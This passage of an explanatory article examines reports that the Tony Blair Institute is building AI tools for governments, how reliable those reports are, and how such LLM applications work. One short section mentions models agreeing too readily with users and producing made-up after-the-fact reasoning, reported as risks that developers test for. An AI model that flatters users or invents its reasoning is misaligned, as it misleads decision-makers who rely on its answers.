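# The Tony Blair Institute's plan to build AI tools for governments and rival Palantir

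## What is the Tony Blair Institute and what does it do for governments?

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) is a not-for-profit think tank and consultancy that Tony Blair, Britain's prime minister from 1997 to 2007, founded in 2016. In January 2026, Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva reported in *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir* that TBI was spending heavily on its own AI tools, which it hoped to sell to governments. Democracy for Sale, an investigative newsletter, published the story, which they worked on with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Most of their sources were unnamed current and former TBI staff, and TBI declined to comment.

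Palantir, which those insiders said TBI wanted to rival, supplies data software to governments. Founders of PayPal started the American company in 2003, in the wake of the September 11 attacks, according to AFP's *Palantir wants to 'defend the West,' but the West is wary* (2026). TBI has mostly sold advice, and the tools it is reportedly building grow out of how it gives that advice.

### The organisation

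Blair formed the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) by merging several organisations he had set up after leaving office, including the Africa Governance Initiative, whose staff had worked alongside African presidents since 2008. TBI is a private company limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders. Members have the votes that shareholders would have in other companies, and they promise a fixed sum, usually a token one, towards the company's debts if it fails. According to TBI's *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025), Blair is the "sole subscribing member" and also the executive chairman, an unpaid role that takes up most of his time. TBI therefore has no shareholders to demand a dividend, and no other member can outvote Blair on its direction.

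TBI employed an average of 786 people in 2024 and had a presence in more than 40 countries at the end of that year. It advises governments and places staff inside them, often in or near the office of the president or prime minister. It also researches policy and publishes papers, many of them about Britain, where it has long campaigned for a national digital identity scheme. Advising governments is by far the larger part of its work. By TBI's count, more than nine in ten of its 122 active projects in 2024 involved supporting governments at the highest level. Its clients have included Rwanda, Sierra Leone, the Indian state of Odisha and several Gulf monarchies. Some governments pay for the work, and donors cover much of the rest, above all Larry Ellison, the founder of the database company Oracle.

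### The delivery unit

TBI mostly advises on "delivery", its word for getting a government to carry out what its leader has promised. The idea comes from Blair's own time in office. Two years after winning a huge majority in 1997, he complained publicly of the "scars on my back" from trying to reform public services. Clement (2022) tells the story in *The Art of Delivery*, written as researcher in residence at No. 10 Downing Street. After his re-election in June 2001, Blair asked Michael Barber, who had been running school reform at the education department, to set up a Prime Minister's Delivery Unit. Barber kept it to around 40 people, who dealt mainly with the four departments covering health, education, transport and home affairs.

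Barber (2009), in *Testimony for Senate Budget Committee Task Force on Performance Management*, explained the method to American senators. In outline it ran like this:

1. The prime minister, after consulting the cabinet, chose about 20 priorities, such as shorter hospital waits and punctual trains.
2. The government set a measurable target and a deadline for each. Nobody was to wait more than four hours in a hospital emergency department by December 2004, for example, and vehicle crime was to fall by 30 per cent by 2005.
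3. The responsible department wrote a plan that included a "trajectory": a forecast of how the figure would move, step by step, from its present level to the target.
4. The unit compared the real figures with the trajectory on a fixed calendar. Blair received a short note every month and held a "stocktake" meeting with each minister every quarter. Every six months the unit ranked all the priorities by how likely they were to succeed.
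5. Where a priority fell behind, the unit stepped in. A conversation with officials was sometimes enough. Harder cases got a six-week review with visits to the front line, and a few needed the prime minister in person.

The trajectory matters most here because it lets a leader see in 2002 that a policy is failing, while there is still time to act. With only a target, the leader would find out in 2005. Barber also valued the trajectory because it forced departments to think about how their plans would affect the numbers.

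Barber told the senators that the government hit about 80 per cent of the targets it had set in 2001, though he was assessing his own unit. Clement gives no percentage but describes a similar record, in which the government met key targets on emergency waiting times, GP appointments and rail punctuality, and missed those on literacy, numeracy and road congestion. It is impossible to tell from either account how much the unit contributed, because Blair's government had also been raising spending on public services since 1998. Some critics thought the targets produced a rigid, top-down culture. But Conway and Howes, writing for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, note that many people still regard the unit as the "gold standard".

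Much of the method is data work that software could plausibly speed up, such as collecting figures, drawing trajectories and drafting the monthly note. The rest depends on authority and personal trust. Ministers turned up to stocktakes because the prime minister chaired them, and Simon Rea, who worked in the unit, told Clement that without the right relationships "we could achieve nothing".

### From Downing Street to African presidencies

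Blair took the method abroad in 2008, when the Africa Governance Initiative began work in Sierra Leone and Rwanda. By 2013 it was also working in Liberia, Guinea, Nigeria, South Sudan and Malawi. In the Tony Blair Institute's *Five Years Supporting Effective Governance* (2013), the initiative's chief executive said the model combined small teams working daily with local officials and a relationship with the president that Blair could offer only because he had led a country himself. The chief executive's favourite example was Sierra Leone, where the team's work in the health ministry had been failing until the president announced that free healthcare for women and young children must start within six months. The deadline gave the new management systems a purpose, and donors paid for the care. The initiative reported that these groups' use of healthcare trebled in the following year.

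An outside view of the same country is less flattering. The United Nations Development Programme asked the African Center for Economic Transformation (ACET) to examine the Strategy and Policy Unit, the president's delivery team in Freetown, after its first year. Ministers signed yearly performance contracts with the president. The unit gathered data from them each quarter and wrote the assessments he used to review their work. Analysts from Blair's office taught the unit's staff to devise measures, keep tracking tables and write briefing notes. ACET's *Functional Review of the Strategy and Policy Unit* (2010) credited the unit with introducing measurable targets and helping to finish the Bumbuna electricity project on time.

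They also recorded much resentment. Ministers complained that they had to fill in much the same template whatever their ministry did, and that the evaluation involved too little dialogue. Many thought the unit cared more about grading them than about helping. Its staff were also supposed to advise the president on strategy, but tracking had crowded that out. The UN money had run out after a year with no clear replacement, and the office did not have a local computer network for sharing files. The case is relevant to anyone planning a delivery dashboard because tracking was the part of the method that took hold fastest, and without enough help and discussion, it turned ministers against the unit.

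Blair and his staff knew that technique could fail without political authority. Hymowitz (2016), in *The art of delivery*, written while he was head of insight and learning at the Africa Governance Initiative, complained of too much attention to technique and too little to political authority and incentives. Blair told ministers in Freetown the same year that the process works only with "the full weight of the presidency behind it", according to a Sierra Leone government account (President's Recovery Priorities, *Quality governance is the worlds biggest change enabler says Tony Blair*, 2016).

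The model spread anyway. No African president or prime minister had a delivery unit when Blair's team arrived in 2008, but half of the continent's governments had one by 2021, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Deliver Better* (2021). By then TBI taught the method as four Ps: prioritisation, policy, planning and performance management. Worldwide, more than 80 countries have tried something similar. Evidence that it works has grown more slowly. Anderson, Ibarra and Javaid (2022) report in *A Case Study of the Sierra Leone Delivery Unit* that little empirical research existed when they began their project in 2019. TBI's own claims are hard to check. For example, it credits one unit with bringing electricity to 3.7 million more households but does not name the country.

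Some governments have closed their delivery units. In the World Bank's *Four ways delivery units in Africa can drive change*, two of the bank's managers blame leaders who kept adding priorities until the units duplicated the work of ministries and fought with them. They still think the units filled a gap, because project monitoring in Tanzania became poor again after its unit closed. They also consider data-tracking systems and dashboards crucial, provided the unit has political backing and regular access to the leader.

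### The turn to technology

TBI's first big technology project was a cloud-based system for vaccination records in Africa, which it launched with Oracle in November 2020. Oracle developed the software, and Lindquist (2020), in *Tony Blair Institute teams with Oracle to fight disease outbreaks in Africa*, an article for Oracle's website, called the partnership a "philanthropic collaboration". Health workers would create an electronic record for each person vaccinated against yellow fever, HPV, polio or measles, and against Covid-19 once a vaccine reached the continent. Polity (2020) reported that the system would issue a QR code as proof of the Covid-19 jab, which people could show when they travelled or went to work. Oracle (2020) named Ghana and Rwanda as the first users and said that Ghana had registered more than 73,000 people in eight days. Computer Weekly's *Tony Blair Institute and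 Oracle combine to launch cloud-based vaccine management* also listed Sierra Leone.

TBI later called its work on vaccine data a "natural extension" of what it already did for African governments. That is understandable, because a delivery unit needs reliable, recent figures and many of the governments TBI advised did not have them. But its role had also changed, since it was now helping to bring a particular company's software to governments that relied on TBI for advice.

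Senegal later used the Oracle system as well. The Tony Blair Institute's *On Leadership* (2024) reports that digital records helped the country raise Covid-19 vaccination coverage by 45 per cent in less than two years. It does not compare Senegal with countries that did not use the system, so how much the software contributed to that rise is unknown.

Technology moved up TBI's list of priorities. In 2021, *Deliver Better* listed it last among four lessons from Africa, saying that data tools could streamline the process. Three years later, *On Leadership* called technology "the primary tool". The commentary lists what a leader's office might use, including simulations of a policy's cost and "digital twins", computer models on which officials can test a measure before adopting it. It also cautions that the fundamentals of delivery stay the same whatever the tools.

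The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) calls its wider programme the "Reimagined State". It argues that the 20th-century model of government no longer works, and that leaders must deliberately rebuild the state for the AI era, with technology at the centre of how it operates and serves people. TBI promises "a new operating system for the state". It made a version of this case in *Governing in the Age of AI*, a 2024 report written with the AI company Faculty. The report predates several generations of AI models and is now mostly of historical interest. When it was published, TBI was urging governments to adopt AI but had not yet, as far as anyone has reported, set up a team to build it. TBI's in-house product team, the AI Incubator, followed in spring 2025, according to Geoghegan and colleagues.

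Harding (2026), in *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair*, reported in September that Blair also wanted governments to embrace AI to help leaders make policy decisions. Blair warned that politicians who fail to adapt face "profound and compounding disadvantage". In 2013, by contrast, the Africa Governance Initiative's chief executive wrote that its job was to support the process of choosing priorities, and that the priorities belonged to governments.

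TBI has also published papers on who controls AI. One, from February 2026, covers how middle-ranking powers could gain influence through open-source AI. Two people from OpenUK, a British open-technology organisation, advised on it. Another paper that month covered AI sovereignty and "structural dependencies", according to the Asian Development Bank's page *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*. A government that bought AI tools from TBI would also have to consider its dependence on TBI.

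### Language models and the applications built on them

The tools described in January 2026 use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to read, write and answer questions mainly by predicting what comes next in very large amounts of text. Training a leading model takes vast computing power, and only a few companies do it.

Far more organisations make applications built on a model. Such an application sends requests to another company's language model and adds its own data, instructions and screens. Suppose a president wants to know why a programme of rural clinics is running late. The application fetches the health ministry's latest figures and the original trajectory. It sends both to the model with the president's question and a standing instruction, perhaps to compare the two and list likely causes of delay. The application then displays the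 model's text reply beside a chart, and the president may never notice that a second company was involved.

Geoghegan and colleagues' unnamed sources say that TBI's AI Incubator works this way and does not plan to compete with ChatGPT or Claude. By their account, TBI would use models built by others and supply the connections to a government's data, the instructions, and an understanding of what a leader's office needs to see. Supporters of the plan inside TBI argue that it knows more about how government works than the big technology companies do.

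## What was reported in January 2026, and how strong is the evidence?

Most of what the public knows about the plan comes from one article that Democracy for Sale published on 8 January 2026. Peter Geoghegan, May Bulman and Beatriz Ramalho da Silva wrote it after a year of interviews with TBI staff, as part of their work on how big technology companies influence government.

Geoghegan and colleagues reported that TBI was spending heavily on the AI Incubator's tools and planned to sell them to governments, particularly authoritarian Gulf states. The tools were meant to help political leaders make decisions, but those the reporters described were unfinished. Insiders called the effort a bid to "rival Palantir", and some thought it "insane" for a non-profit to compete with the big technology companies. The reporters also wrote that Larry Ellison was going to fund the Incubator but changed his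 mind, so TBI took money from elsewhere in the organisation.

### Where the claims come from

The reporters spoke to "dozens" of current and former TBI staff over the year, but probably fewer discussed the Incubator. They cite "multiple sources" for the Incubator's existence but don't say how many.

The article has six quotations from unnamed people, not counting fragments of a few words. The reporters use labels such as "one source" and "another former staff member", so the quotations could come from as few as two people or as many as six. Five are from former employees. The reporters do not give the status of the person quoted in the sixth, or say whether anyone they quote worked in the Incubator itself.

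The reporters also quote a TBI job advert that was live when they published. A copy on a recruitment site, Tony Blair Institute's *Principal Applied AI Engineer*, has a closing date of 11 January 2026, three days after the article came out. Its job title differs slightly from the one the reporters give, but it contains both phrases they quote, including the Incubator's "mission to reinvent government leadership". TBI also wrote in the advert that the team builds AI systems for public services and provides "data-driven insights directly to world leaders". Because the advert comes from TBI itself, it is good evidence that the Incubator exists and is building tools for leaders.

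Older job adverts support the reported launch in spring 2025. TBI called the team "brand new" in its advert *Applied AI Engineer*, which a jobs site stored in May 2025. Its posting for the same job on data.org had a deadline of 29 May.

The adverts do not show whether TBI intends to sell what it builds. In the January advert, TBI asked engineers to understand "customer needs" and to work inside governments abroad, which would equally suit a company with something to sell or a consultancy that builds tools for the governments it already advises. TBI did not mention prices, licences or the Gulf. It asked applicants for a commitment to "democratic governance" and told them they could shape how democracies adopt AI, which does not fit easily with the insiders' account of the intended buyers.

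The second document is TBI's accounts. The reporters wrote that TBI lost £3.2 million ($4.3 million) in 2024, and TBI gave the same dollar figure in a summary published on 2 October 2025. Before tax and currency movements, which accounted for most of the loss, the deficit was $1.2 million on turnover of $161.3 million. TBI had aimed roughly to break even that year.

If the Incubator opened in spring 2025, AI spending cannot have caused the loss, because the accounts stop at the end of December 2024. Readers could easily conclude otherwise, since the reporters mention the loss alongside the Incubator and the job cuts. The accounts also end too early to show whether TBI has been "spending heavily" on the tools, a claim that rests on unnamed sources.

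Two critics spoke under their own names. Rachel Coldicutt, who directs the research company Careful Industries, doubted that building tools would be profitable. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who had already criticised TBI's proposals on AI and copyright, objected to governments using AI to develop policy. Both were responding to the reporters' description of the plan, and neither claimed to have seen it. Their comments are therefore relevant to whether the plan is wise, but they don't add evidence that it exists.

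The table sorts the main claims by the best support available for each.

| Claim | Type of support | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| TBI has an AI Incubator | Document | TBI's job adverts; several unnamed sources agree |
| The Incubator began in spring 2025 | Document | The reporters give no source, but TBI called the team "brand new" in May 2025 |
| It is building tools to help leaders make decisions | Document | TBI's January 2026 advert; unnamed insiders agree |
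| TBI made a loss in 2024 | Document | TBI's accounts |
| TBI plans to sell the tools to governments, particularly in the Gulf | Several unnamed sources | The reporters name no customer, contract or price |
| The aim is to "rival Palantir" | Several unnamed sources | The reporters quote only one person at any length on this |
| Ellison was going to fund the Incubator, then decided not to | Several unnamed sources | The reporters give no date or reason |
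| Senior leaders hope to turn TBI into a technology company | Unnamed sources, number unclear | The leaders "are said to be hoping" for this |
| The products exist only on PowerPoint slides | One unnamed source | A former employee |
| The move into technology was the "main reason" for the restructuring | One unnamed source | A former employee |
| Blair sees the Incubator as his legacy | One unnamed source | A former employee |
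| TBI's losses have something to do with the Incubator | Reporters' inference | They imply a link, but the 2024 accounts predate the launch |

The documents mostly support the less contentious claims. TBI, a think tank that has long urged governments to adopt AI, has hired engineers to build AI tools and has said so publicly. The claims that made the story newsworthy, about Palantir, the Gulf and Ellison, all depend on unnamed sources.

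### "Rival Palantir" and "insane"

The headline, *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir*, presents the rivalry as Blair's own aim. In the text, the reporters more carefully attribute the comparison to insiders. They write that insiders "describe" the effort as a bid to rival Palantir, and later that insiders "have raised concerns" that TBI wants to become the "new Palantir", so some insiders meant the comparison as a warning.

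One source went further, saying that "some senior staff used the Palantir comparison often" and were "obsessed" with the idea that they could rival technology companies. This claim is more damaging because it concerns what TBI's managers wanted, not just how critics saw the institute. But it is one person's recollection of what others said, and the source did not identify the senior staff. Managers can also admire a company's success without planning to compete with it.

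TBI has not published a goal of rivalling Palantir, as far as anyone has reported. It does not mention the company in the January 2026 advert or in the summary of its 2024 accounts. The safest reading is that some people inside TBI talked about the Incubator as a potential rival to Palantir, and at least one of them thought the bosses were serious about it.

The description of the plan as "insane" also comes from unnamed staff. Geoghegan and colleagues attribute this view to "some" insiders, but the only full quotation is from one former employee, who asked how TBI could compete with a company like OpenAI and why it did not find a partner instead. No document could confirm or refute such a judgement, but it shows that the plan had opponents inside TBI. The reporters also presented the supporters' case.

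### How far to trust the sources

The sources may have had a grievance. TBI laid off dozens of people towards the end of 2025, and the former employee who blamed the move into technology for the restructuring may have been among them. Someone who has lost a job because of a new project is unlikely to describe it generously. Former employees' information might also have been out of date. A former employee could know that the products were only slides in the autumn without knowing what the engineers had built by January.

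But some of the interviews probably took place before the layoffs. The same reporters had investigated Ellison's influence on TBI in 2025, and Geoghegan and Bulman discussed that work on a podcast in September, as The New Statesman's *Who does the Tony Blair Institute really work for?* (2025) records. By then the two newsrooms had interviewed 29 current and former staff, most of them anonymously, according to an extract in Canary Trap's *Inside the Tony Blair Institute*. They also used public records and documents obtained under freedom of information laws. Any remarks about the Incubator from those interviews cannot have been reactions to the later job cuts, but the reporters do not date the quotations, so it is impossible to tell which, if any, are that old.

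The sources also knew TBI from the inside. The former employee who called the plan insane recalled an "obsession" that "we should build it, we should own it" and then license it out, which sounds like a memory of an argument with colleagues. Their anonymity is understandable, since staff who criticise a well-connected employer by name may struggle to find another job in the field.

The insiders' account mostly matches the documents it can be checked against. The Incubator exists, it is recruiting engineers, and TBI describes its purpose much as the insiders do. This makes it less likely that the insiders invented the rest. It is weaker evidence for their claims about private matters, such as Ellison's change of mind, because people who know that a team exists can still be wrong about why a donor withdrew.

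The newsletter, Democracy for Sale, has a point of view. It describes its mission as uncovering the influence of big technology companies on politics, and it asks readers to pay for that work at the end of the article. The reporters write that Blair is "getting in on the tech bro act". Readers can discount the tone and still take the reporting seriously, particularly because the reporters usually make clear which claims come from insiders.

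### TBI's response

Geoghegan and colleagues say that they told TBI about every point in the article before publication and that it declined to comment. TBI therefore passed up a chance to deny that it was building tools to sell, or that Ellison had pulled out. This supports the story only slightly, because organisations often refuse to discuss unannounced products or donors whether or not a report is accurate.

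TBI was more forthcoming with the same newsletter that September about its Global Network for Change, a membership scheme for companies. Democracy for Sale and Lighthouse Reports had found internal documents offering members "networking" at party conferences, for fees starting at $25,000 a year. TBI replied that it had broken no rules and did not lobby on members' behalf.

A source told the newsletter that at least one company had paid £500,000 to join, and the reporters sent TBI further questions. Geoghegan (2026) published TBI's response on 30 September in *Tony's minor tantrum*. TBI accused the newsletter of a "partisan anti-TBI agenda" and of using TBI as "clickbait" to support its business, and said, "We will not be engaging with you any further on this."

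Geoghegan took this to mean that TBI had more or less stopped talking to the newsletter, though "on this" could refer only to the membership story. The reply came almost nine months after the Incubator article and concerned a different one, so it should not be read as a denial of anything reported in January. TBI attacked the journalists' motives and answered none of their questions. The accusation makes TBI less likely to give this newsletter its own account of the Incubator, so that account would probably have to come from other journalists or TBI's own publications.

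### What other outlets have added

As of early December 2026, no other news organisation appears to have independently confirmed the central claims. There also appears to be no published correction, and no later statement from TBI about the Incubator's plans.

The one substantial follow-up is a commentary in The Drey Dossier, a newsletter whose author has written about Ellison and Oracle for months. It appeared about three days after the article and has no new reporting on the Incubator. The Drey Dossier argues that Ellison is using TBI to build a competitor to Palantir that Oracle could not build openly. In April 2024, Oracle and Palantir announced a partnership in which Palantir agreed to move its Foundry software onto Oracle's cloud. According to the newsletter, the move let Oracle's engineers watch how the software performed, and TBI could now use what they learned.

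The partnership is real, but the author offers no evidence that Oracle passed any such knowledge to TBI. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the article that prompted it. The author describes TBI as "funded entirely" by Ellison, but Geoghegan and colleagues' sources said that he had declined to fund the Incubator. Some governments also pay TBI for its advice. The author writes that TBI lost $4.3 million in 2024 "while pouring money into this pivot", repeating as fact a link between the loss and the pivot that the dates rule out. Second-hand accounts of the story may therefore make stronger claims than the reporters did.

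A May 2026 report by POLITICO is more useful because TBI commented on the record. The story, which the website Viral Showbiz Pinay reposted as *Tony Blair's consultancy doubles down on AI and restructures in Europe* (2026), covers a restructuring that would affect TBI's Brussels office. Responding to a report that it would cut staff as it turned towards AI, TBI said it was carrying out an organisational review and "evolving" its operating model "as we focus on governing in the age of AI". POLITICO added that TBI would open a centre for "leading in the age of AI" that autumn and wanted to become governments' leading partner in the global AI race.

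This statement is the closest TBI has come to confirming the direction that former staff described. TBI said it was reorganising around AI, which makes it more plausible that the same shift led to the layoffs of late 2025. But the statement does not mention the Incubator, and a "partner" to governments could sell them software or only advise them, as TBI has always done.

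## What is the institute's AI Incubator building, and how would it work?

Laura Gilbert, TBI's senior director of AI and one of the Incubator's two leaders, described its work publicly before the newsletter did. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Andrew Grill, Digitally Curious' *From Particle Physics to Parliament*, she said TBI was bringing in specialists in AI, data and security to deliver products designed for governments. She called the team a "tech incubator".

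### The team and its remit

The other leader is Benedict Macon-Cooney, a former speechwriter, according to Geoghegan and colleagues. Gilbert trained as a particle physicist and worked in finance and medical technology before joining Downing Street in September 2020. There she founded 10DS, the prime minister's data science team, and later i.AI, the British government's Incubator for AI. She left in January 2025 for the Ellison Institute of Technology, which Larry Ellison funds. While there, she spent one day a week on loan to TBI, according to her speaker biography for the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Geoghegan and colleagues write that she moved to TBI after four months, which fits the Incubator's launch in spring 2025.

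When the Tony Blair Institute advertised for engineers that spring, it said the Incubator would build AI systems for public services and supply analysis directly to world leaders, partly through a "fast-response data science unit" for urgent questions. By January 2026 the institute had added fraud detection to the list of systems its engineers might work on. The Incubator's planned work is therefore broader than the tools for leaders that the newsletter described.

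Unnamed insiders told the reporters that the Incubator would build on existing language models, and Gilbert's remarks and the job adverts support this. Gilbert spoke of how "we wrap those large language models". TBI asked for applicants who knew LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to documents and other software, and had experience writing instructions for models. It also asked for PyTorch, which developers use to train models, but nothing in the adverts suggests that TBI intends to train a large language model of its own.

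### What the products would do

Geoghegan and colleagues mention two unfinished products, each in only part of a sentence. The first is a "delivery dashboard", meant to use AI to advise political leaders on decisions. An ordinary dashboard shows whether a programme is on course, as Michael Barber's delivery unit did for Blair in monthly notes. The AI would presumably also suggest why a programme has fallen behind and what the leader could do about it.

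The second product is the "policy black box", though "black box" may be a staff nickname. One former employee said that governments could "dump all their policies and it will crunch and come up with something". The description is dismissive, but taken literally it means software that reads a government's existing policies and drafts new proposals. The source did not explain whether the software would look for gaps and contradictions, estimate what a proposal would cost, or simply generate ideas.

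In her interview, Gilbert said that TBI was looking at "policy generation", including an option that would deliberately produce wild, unworkable policies. Officials could use these to question which constraints they really had to accept. She presented this as brainstorming, a more modest aim than telling a government what to do. She said her team was also working with an unnamed world leader who wanted high-quality briefings and more control over how staff prepared them.

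TBI published a grander version of the idea before the Incubator existed. In a 2024 report excerpted in beSpacific's *Governing in the Age of AI*, TBI and Faculty imagined ministers making decisions with the help of a "National Policy Twin". The black box might be based on it, but no source links the two.

Accounts differ on how much of this existed. A former employee told the reporters that the products "exist on PowerPoint slides" and that the team had made "very little progress". Gilbert said in 2025 that her team was building its first products and that they should be "fairly public very soon". Both accounts could be true if the former employee's information was out of date. Gilbert was recruiting, which gave her a reason to sound optimistic, and she did not say that the unnamed leader was already using a finished tool.

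The British government has shown that a small team can build something like the delivery dashboard quickly. In *Rewiring the State*, a conference talk, Mulgrew (2026) described one that 10DS had built a couple of weeks earlier and that Downing Street's delivery staff already used every day. Mulgrew, head of digital transformation there, said it helps them challenge the reports they receive on major projects. They can check whether a department is habitually too optimistic, whether it rates too many risks "amber" (the middle of a traffic-light scale), and whether its past remedies worked.

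10DS works inside the government whose reports it analyses, whereas TBI would have to negotiate access to reports and staff with every client. Mulgrew said that even in Downing Street, the prime minister's backing is not enough to make departments share data.

Mulgrew's closest counterpart to the policy black box is a simulation tool that estimates how a change to Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, would affect household finances. But officials supply the proposed change themselves. Software that writes the proposals is harder to judge, because there may be no calculation behind them to check.

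### How developers build such tools

TBI appears not to have published a design for any of its tools. But developers usually build this kind of software in much the same way, and TBI's adverts and Gilbert's remarks give some idea of which parts her team cares about.

Developers start by collecting material such as laws, plans, ministry reports and monthly figures. Some of it will be scanned letters, or spreadsheets in which two ministries use different names for the same district. Developers have to extract the text, make the figures consistent, record where each item came from and when, and decide who may see what. In its spring 2025 *Data Engineer* advert, the Tony Blair Institute sought someone to build private cloud systems with controlled access. The institute asked for strong experience of Amazon's cloud and did not mention Oracle's, which is weak evidence against the theory that the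 Incubator is secretly an Oracle project.

This first stage may be the hardest in the countries TBI advises. TBI argued in a 2026 paper that AI will not transform government without well-governed data. In its summary of the paper on its *Shaping policy & debate* page, TBI warns that AI could otherwise expose a state's dysfunctions instead of fixing them.

Next, the software has to find the passages relevant to a question, because sending a model every document a government owns for each question would be impractical. Developers split the documents into short passages and convert each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the question in the same way and picks out the passages whose numbers are closest to it. A search for "late school buildings" can therefore find a report on "delays to classroom construction",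 even though the two phrases share no important words.

Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, and in January 2026 TBI listed it among the skills it wanted in a new hire. That person would also organise legislation, parliamentary records, policy documents and operational data so that AI systems could retrieve and interpret them. For figures, developers generally get better results by querying a database directly. A search by meaning may return last year's total as readily as this month's, because the sentences containing them look almost identical.

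The software then combines the question, the passages, the latest figures and its standing instructions into a prompt, the text it sends to the model. The instructions might require the model to use only the supplied material, cite a source for each claim and indicate when evidence is missing.

Gilbert put most emphasis on this stage. She recalled asking a chatbot the same question about North Sea oil three times in front of a senior politician. It gave a summary, then an account of the commercial interests, then a history. Someone who saw only one of those answers might think it covered the whole subject. Her team was therefore designing tools that first find out what the user needs. Before drafting a speech, for instance, the software would ask about the audience, the tone and the points to include.

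TBI also asked for experience of "agentic workflows", in which a model takes several steps on its own before it answers. It might search for a report, run a calculation and then search again based on the result. This lets it handle harder questions, but an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

Developers check the draft before anyone relies on it. Ordinary software can confirm that every cited document exists and that every figure matches the database. Confirming that a passage supports the sentence that cites it is harder, so developers may use a second model or ask people to check a sample. Links to the sources also help, and the tool that Gilbert's team at i.AI built for public consultations linked its summary to the individual responses.

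Asking a model to justify its answer is a weaker check. Gilbert warned that a model asked for its reasoning after answering is "faking the reasoning", though she thought the result could still be useful for brainstorming. Models may also agree too readily with users. Mulgrew gave the example of a user who suggests cutting income tax to zero and receives enthusiastic support. 10DS tests its tools for this before release and warns users about it, and Mulgrew said the team had seen relatively little of it so far.

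Finally, the software displays the answer, ideally with its sources and the date of each figure. Developers must decide who sees the answer first. Gilbert wants leaders to be able to question their staff directly, because in her experience ministers receive heavily filtered information. Having an official review each answer first brings back some of that filtering, but without that review, a mistake could reach the president before anyone who knows the programme has seen it.

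### An illustration: 1,000 classrooms

The figures in this example are invented, and it does not describe an actual TBI product. A president has promised to build 1,000 classrooms by the end of December. By the end of June builders have finished 400, and they are completing 50 a month. With six months left, the forecast is:

400 + (6 × 50) = 700 classrooms

To keep the promise, they would have to build the remaining 600 at a rate of:

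600 ÷ 6 = 100 classrooms a month

The pace must therefore double. A delivery unit in 2001 would have made the same calculation, and a spreadsheet is the better tool for it because anyone can inspect the formula.

The language model becomes useful when the president asks why the programme is late. Suppose 20 district education offices each send a monthly report. The model could go through them all in a few minutes, find that nine districts complain of late cement deliveries and four of land disputes, and draft a one-page note with a link to each report. It could also suggest responses, such as buying cement centrally. An official could do the same work, but it might take a day or two each month.

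| Step | Who or what does it | Result | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the finished classrooms | District offices | 400 | Some have no roof or desks, or two offices count the same one |
| Forecast the December total | Arithmetic | 700 | The pace changes, perhaps because of the rainy season |
| Work out the pace needed | Arithmetic | 100 a month | The original count is wrong |
| Find reports of delays | Search software | Passages from 20 districts | It misses a scanned report or returns an old one |
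| Explain the delays | Language model | Cement is the main problem | It confuses the most common complaint with the most important one, or makes up a cause |
| Suggest a response | Language model | Buy cement centrally | It has not been given the law that forbids this |
| Decide what to do | The president and officials | An order to the ministry | They trust a fluent note too much |

The most damaging error could come from the first row. If one in ten of the "finished" classrooms is unusable, and that rate has held throughout, the real total is 360 and the real pace is 45 a month. The forecast then falls to 630, and builders would need to complete about 107 a month, roughly 2.4 times their actual pace. No check on the model's writing would catch the mistake, because the note would match the database, so someone would have to visit the schools to find it.

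The forecast also depends on which months the dashboard averages, and the screen may not show this. If builders averaged 50 a month over the whole programme but only 30 a month since April, a forecast based on recent months would be 580 instead of 700. Both calculations are valid, so the president needs to know which one the dashboard uses and whether there is a reason to expect the pace to recover.

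The model's explanation needs similar care. Nine districts mention cement and only four mention land, but land could be the bigger problem if those four districts were due to build half of the classrooms. A well-designed tool would connect each complaint to the number of classrooms it affects. Even then, the reports contain only what district officials chose to write down, and an official who has mismanaged a contract may blame cement instead.

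### Where the Incubator stood in late 2026

As of early December 2026, TBI does not appear to have announced a finished Incubator product, a formal pilot or a paying customer. The closest thing to a pilot on the public record is Gilbert's work with the unnamed world leader in 2025. TBI could be testing tools privately, since governments often keep such work confidential, but outsiders cannot judge how well any such tools work.

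TBI's job adverts show that it kept organising itself to build AI products after the newsletter's article. In its *Client Engagement & Delivery Lead* advert, which closed in February 2026, TBI referred to an AI Business Unit containing an "AI Innovation Lab" that develops products for governments. TBI called the unit the "AI & Innovation business unit" in another advert with the same deadline. The Lab could be the Incubator under a new name, or a separate team working alongside it. TBI has not publicly explained how the two are related, as far as anyone has reported.

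The clearest sign of TBI's intentions is its *Director* advert for a head of product management, which closed in April 2026. This person would report to TBI's senior director for commercial work and partnerships and make sure that products were "commercially viable". TBI asked for experience of pricing and, ideally, knowledge of how to launch products on a market. Its January advert for an engineer mentioned no prices, so the *Director* advert is much better evidence that TBI means to charge for at least some of its AI products. It supports the insiders' account on that point but does not identify any buyers.

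TBI also seems to have become more open to working with other companies. The former employee who called the plan "insane" had complained of an obsession with building and owning everything. The new director would decide case by case whether TBI should build a product, develop it with a partner or buy it. TBI may have changed its strategy, or the former employee may have overstated how fixed the original plan was.

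It is less clear how the centre that POLITICO reported on in May 2026 relates to the Incubator. TBI was due to open it in the autumn, but no opening appears to have been announced by early December. The report, which Viral Showbiz Pinay reposted, does not mention the Incubator or say what the centre would do. The centre's theme, "leading in the age of AI", would suit a training programme for politicians at least as well as a software team.

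TBI published new reports on AI that autumn. Koopman (2026) reported on 21 September, in *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'*, that TBI was calling for a far bigger system of independent testing. TBI does not appear to have published any independent tests of the Incubator's tools.

There is also no public sign that the Incubator has changed leaders, although TBI was restructuring for much of the year. In November 2026, Gilbert was still arguing for AI in policymaking in the Heywood Quarterly, a journal about government (Gilbert (2026), *How AI can transform policymaking*).

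## What does Palantir sell, and how close does the plan come to it?

Palantir sells software that connects an organisation's scattered databases and lets its staff act on what they find. Its first customers were American intelligence agencies hunting terrorists, and it now also sells to armies, health services, carmakers and oil companies. TBI's insiders were comparing a few unfinished tools with software that large organisations already use in their daily work.

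### The products

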